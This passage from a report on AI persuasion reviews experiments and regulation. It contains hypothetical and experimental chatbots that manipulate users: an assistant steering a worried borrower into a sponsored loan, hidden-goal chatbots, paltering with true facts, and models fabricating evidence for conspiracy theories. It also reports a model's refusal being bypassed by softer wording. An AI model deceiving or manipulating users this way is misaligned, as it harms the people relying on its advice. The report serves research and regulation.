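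For the late-night loan, an equivalent notice might tell the woman that the assistant's owner earns a fee from this lender and has instructed the assistant to recommend it. Unlike the label "AI-generated", this would give her a reason to compare lenders. However, a notice can only disclose a purpose that somebody wrote down. If the assistant's habit of encouraging her came from its training, there would be no instruction to disclose. The company could also describe its instructions misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

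### Tools that flag manipulation as it happens

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested DISARM, an interface that points out manipulative phrases in a chatbot's replies, which a warning at the start of a conversation can't do. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags appeared under the replies that had used a manipulative tactic. They could open any tagged reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

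With DISARM, people moved 3.3 points towards the belief that the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points without it, a reduction of 78%. But DISARM didn't have to detect anything. The researchers made the manipulating model plan its tactic before each reply, and the interface displayed that plan, which no company that wanted to manipulate people would supply.

The researchers also tried and failed to identify the tactics from the text alone. When two of them labelled the same 100 replies, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. The experiment therefore estimates what accurate warnings could achieve, but no tool that provides them is available yet.

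DISARM made people rate the chatbot as much less ethical and well-intentioned, but it reduced their intention to act on the chatbot's advice by less. People went along with the conversation without any sign of resistance in about 40% of their messages, some of which were sent before the first warning. They questioned the chatbot's motives about a sixth as often as they challenged what it told them. Everyone had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether a warning makes people leave, which may be the most sensible response to a manipulative adviser.

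Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a tool that did have to find the manipulation itself. It appears beside the chat as an animated dog, which barks when a separate language model thinks a reply contains one of five tactics:

- flattery
- favouring a brand
- claiming human feelings or memories
- slipping in a subject the user hadn't raised
- encouraging something harmful

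The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot used each tactic at set points in both tasks, and after each tactic the participant made a choice, such as which of two hotels to book. The researchers compared four groups, each with a different version of the tool, to a fifth group without it. Each group had 30 people.

| Version | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer |
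|---|---|
| No tool | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically reliable difference. In one choice, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its rival. Half of the people with no tool picked it, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warning. The briefings may well help too, but groups of 30 are too small to tell. The results also don't show why requiring a reply didn't help, though writing it may have taken attention away from the choice.

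The warning changed decisions without making people more aware of manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the planned tactics. Afterwards, all five groups gave similar ratings of how much manipulation they had experienced. A company that tested a warning by asking users whether they had noticed manipulation could therefore wrongly conclude that the warning had no effect.

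The tool's mistakes would matter more in ordinary use. Among people who saw the dismissable warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 replies that the researchers had scripted to be manipulative and flagged 4.1 of the 18 ordinary ones, so about a third of its warnings were false alarms. These counts assume that every reply followed its script, but human coders who checked a sample found the intended manipulation in only 88% of the replies scripted to contain it.

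In the experiment, more than a third of replies were manipulative. If only 1 in 20 of an ordinary assistant's replies were, then over 100 replies the same tool would flag about four of the five manipulative ones and about 21 of the other 95. About five in six warnings would be false, and most people would soon ignore them. The published comparison covers only the steered choices, so the tool may also have put people off good suggestions.

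A tool like this has to read every message, including the woman's notes about her debts and her partner. For this reason, Poonsiriwong and colleagues want future versions to run on the user's device, though the one they tested ran on a researcher's server. They also point out that the tool could learn which users are easiest to steer, so someone would need to audit it as well as the chatbot.

### What an accuracy rule does, and what it misses

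A company could restrict what its chatbot writes instead of warning people about it. The most obvious restriction is to forbid false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it.

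| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims that were false when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The first two rows show that the model could mislead people about as well as it could correct them, and that its ordinary safeguards did little to stop it. Complaints and satisfaction scores would be a poor way to find such a chatbot, because in both experiments the misleading version got higher ratings from its users than the correcting version did from its own, both for the strength of its arguments and for how new its information was.

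Adding a sentence or two to the instructions removed more than 60% of the misleading effect and didn't clearly weaken the correcting effect. Disclosing the model's purpose had failed to provide this selective protection. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was told to promote the theory, it didn't do so, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which accounts for part of the improvement.

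When the model did argue for the theory with accurate claims, it raised belief by roughly 8 points, 64% of the standard version's effect. It picked out suggestive facts, dropped the context and left people to draw the wrong conclusion, which psychologists call paltering. Checking each claim separately won't catch this, because every claim may be true. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard model raised belief by 11.5 points.

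The loan pitch might contain only true statements. The repayments are £79 a month, and the woman hasn't been sleeping. An accuracy rule would let the assistant write both and leave out the total of £4,770. The rule would probably weaken this pitch less than it weakened the conspiracy arguments, because far more true facts support moving out than support a false conspiracy theory. This is an inference, but it fits the earlier finding that false claims weren't what made chatbots persuasive about British policies.

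A company would also need a rule about completeness, such as requiring the assistant to state the total cost and name a cheaper alternative whenever it recommends a loan. Researchers could test the rule by giving people a choice of lenders and varying whether the sponsored loan is the best available. A good rule would reduce the number of people who take the sponsored loan when a better one is available, and leave that number unchanged when the sponsored loan is the best.

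In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues tried four newer models and told them they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 23, 21 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in 21.4% of cases and usually argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% to 89% for the other three.

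So a developer can build a model that mostly won't promote false beliefs, even when instructed to. But this protection depends on the model identifying the belief as false. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, ran the chatbot in the disclosure experiment and agreed to argue for nearly all of the experiment's 60 policies. The exception was a flat tax that would raise taxes for people on lower incomes, which it refused to argue for in half of the test runs. After Rauchfleisch and Jungherr softened the wording, it agreed every time.

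Costello and colleagues also tested whether a correction could undo the deception. After people had answered the final questions, a second AI conversation told them that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes, from researchers who had the full conversation and knew what was false in it. An ordinary user would have to discover the deception first, and by then a borrower might already have signed a loan agreement.

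In the experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were somewhat harder to persuade. Nobody assigned people to use AI frequently, so something other than experience may have protected the frequent users.

### Limits on memory, reply length and friendliness

The evidence so far suggests that turning off an assistant's memory wouldn't do much to protect users from its influence. Memory hardly changed how close people felt to a chatbot in the trials that lasted days or weeks, and personal information added less than half a point to persuasion about politics. Advice about someone's own life is a partial exception, since personal details may have made people slightly more likely to follow it.

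Removing memory would also remove the record of the woman's credit cards, which would let an honest assistant warn her against another loan. A narrower limit might work better, such as keeping notes about her mood, sleep and relationships out of the text the model reads when she asks about money. Researchers could test this by comparing an assistant that has all the notes about a user with one that has only the financial notes and one that has none. Each assistant would recommend a good loan to some people and a bad one to others.

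The AI lost its whole lead over expert debaters when its replies were shorter and slower, but people also felt they had learned less. Asking for brevity didn't make a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories detectably less persuasive. A length limit could even make the loan pitch worse, by giving the assistant a reason to leave out the total cost. A company that wanted to slow its assistant down could limit the delay to cases where the assistant recommends something the user would find hard to undo.

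A limit on relationship-seeking behaviour would take less away from users. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used distant chatbots found them about as helpful as people who used friendly ones did, and were less attached to them. It isn't clear that such a limit would reduce persuasion, since a warm manner made the assistant in the Harborview experiment less persuasive. The main argument for the limit is that it would reduce attachment, which could matter when an assistant tells someone how worried it will be if they refuse.

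A ban on chatbots pleading with users who say goodbye would be easier to enforce than a general limit on warmth, because a company or regulator could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' test with simulated goodbyes after every update.

### What the AI companies have committed to measure

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion until the company removed it in April 2025. The company said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it, on the grounds that nobody understood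 it well enough yet.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. All three companies revise these documents often, so an assessor should check the current versions.

Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind tested one model with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, on public policy, finance and health. Google DeepMind (2026) describes nine studies, which included simulated investments to test whether the AI could change people's behaviour as well as their beliefs. The researchers explicitly told the model to manipulate people, so the studies estimate what someone could do by misusing it.

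DeepMind's threshold concerns harm on a severe scale, so an assistant could stay far below it and still talk thousands of people into poor loans. To find out what an ordinary assistant does to its users, a company would have to test the product it sells, with its real instructions, commercial arrangements and stored notes.

### What the law requires

Several laws now apply to persuasive chatbots. They differ mainly in whether they require a company to identify the AI, disclose a message's purpose or avoid a harmful result.

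| Law | In force since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious |
| New York's law on AI companions | November 2025 | Remind users that they are not talking with a human, and have a procedure for signs of suicidal thoughts |
| California's law on companion chatbots (SB 243) | January 2026 | Tell users that the chatbot is artificial if they could reasonably be misled, with extra reminders for minors, and have a procedure for suicidal thoughts |
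| EU Regulation 2024/900 | October 2025 | Identify political adverts, name their sponsors and explain any targeting that uses personal data |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | 2 February 2025 | Do not use manipulative techniques that cause significant harm |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act is the provision most like the label that made no difference. It requires companies to design chatbots so that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) says that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI to December 2027 but did not change this duty. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15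 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The exception for obvious cases is narrow. In *Always read the label*, the law firm Reed Smith advises companies to assume that general-purpose chatbots will not qualify for it. Yet nearly everyone in the disclosure experiment recognised the chatbot without help. The label should matter more where people can't tell they are talking to an AI, as on Reddit, where the Zurich researchers' AI accounts posed as people. It may protect people from such deception even if it doesn't protect them from the arguments of an assistant they know to be software.

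The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) go a little further for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. Agents should disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". In the loan case, that person seems to be the woman herself, so the wording may not cover a fee from the lender. The guidelines are not binding. They also state that a system can meet its duties under Article 50 and still break the Act's other rules.

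The two American laws deal with companions more directly. New York's law covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters, so it might well cover the woman's assistant. Companies must remind users that they are talking to an AI at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. For users a company knows to be minors, California requires a reminder every three hours that also suggests taking a break.

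The procedures for suicidal thoughts address a serious danger, but the reminders have the same weakness as the European label. Participants in the four-week trial knew they were talking with a chatbot, and many still stayed to say goodbye to it. Reminders might counter the growing belief that AI systems have feelings, although "this is not a human" doesn't contradict that belief.

Regulation 2024/900 follows the approach that worked better. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, it requires political adverts to name their sponsors and, if the advertiser used personal data to choose the audience, to explain the logic of that choice. They modelled their purpose disclosure on the regulation, but note that it doesn't govern AI chatbots. Similar rules would have to cover chatbots, and commercial as well as political advice, before they could help the woman.

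Of these rules, only *Article 5* bans manipulation outright. It covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, which matters because a model can pick up manipulative habits in training without anyone intending it. Article 5(1)(b) also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", though having two credit card debts may not count as such a situation.

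The woman is borrowing in pounds, so she probably lives in the UK and would have to rely on British consumer and credit law instead. For a borrower in the EU, Article 5 prohibits the technique only if it appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, authorities must assess each case on its own facts.

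A chat log cannot prove that a particular user would have decided differently without the pitch. But the article also covers the behaviour of "a group of persons", and a randomised trial can measure a change in a group. A regulator with access to a company's records could compare how many users borrowed with and without the pitch, then find out what happened to the extra borrowers.
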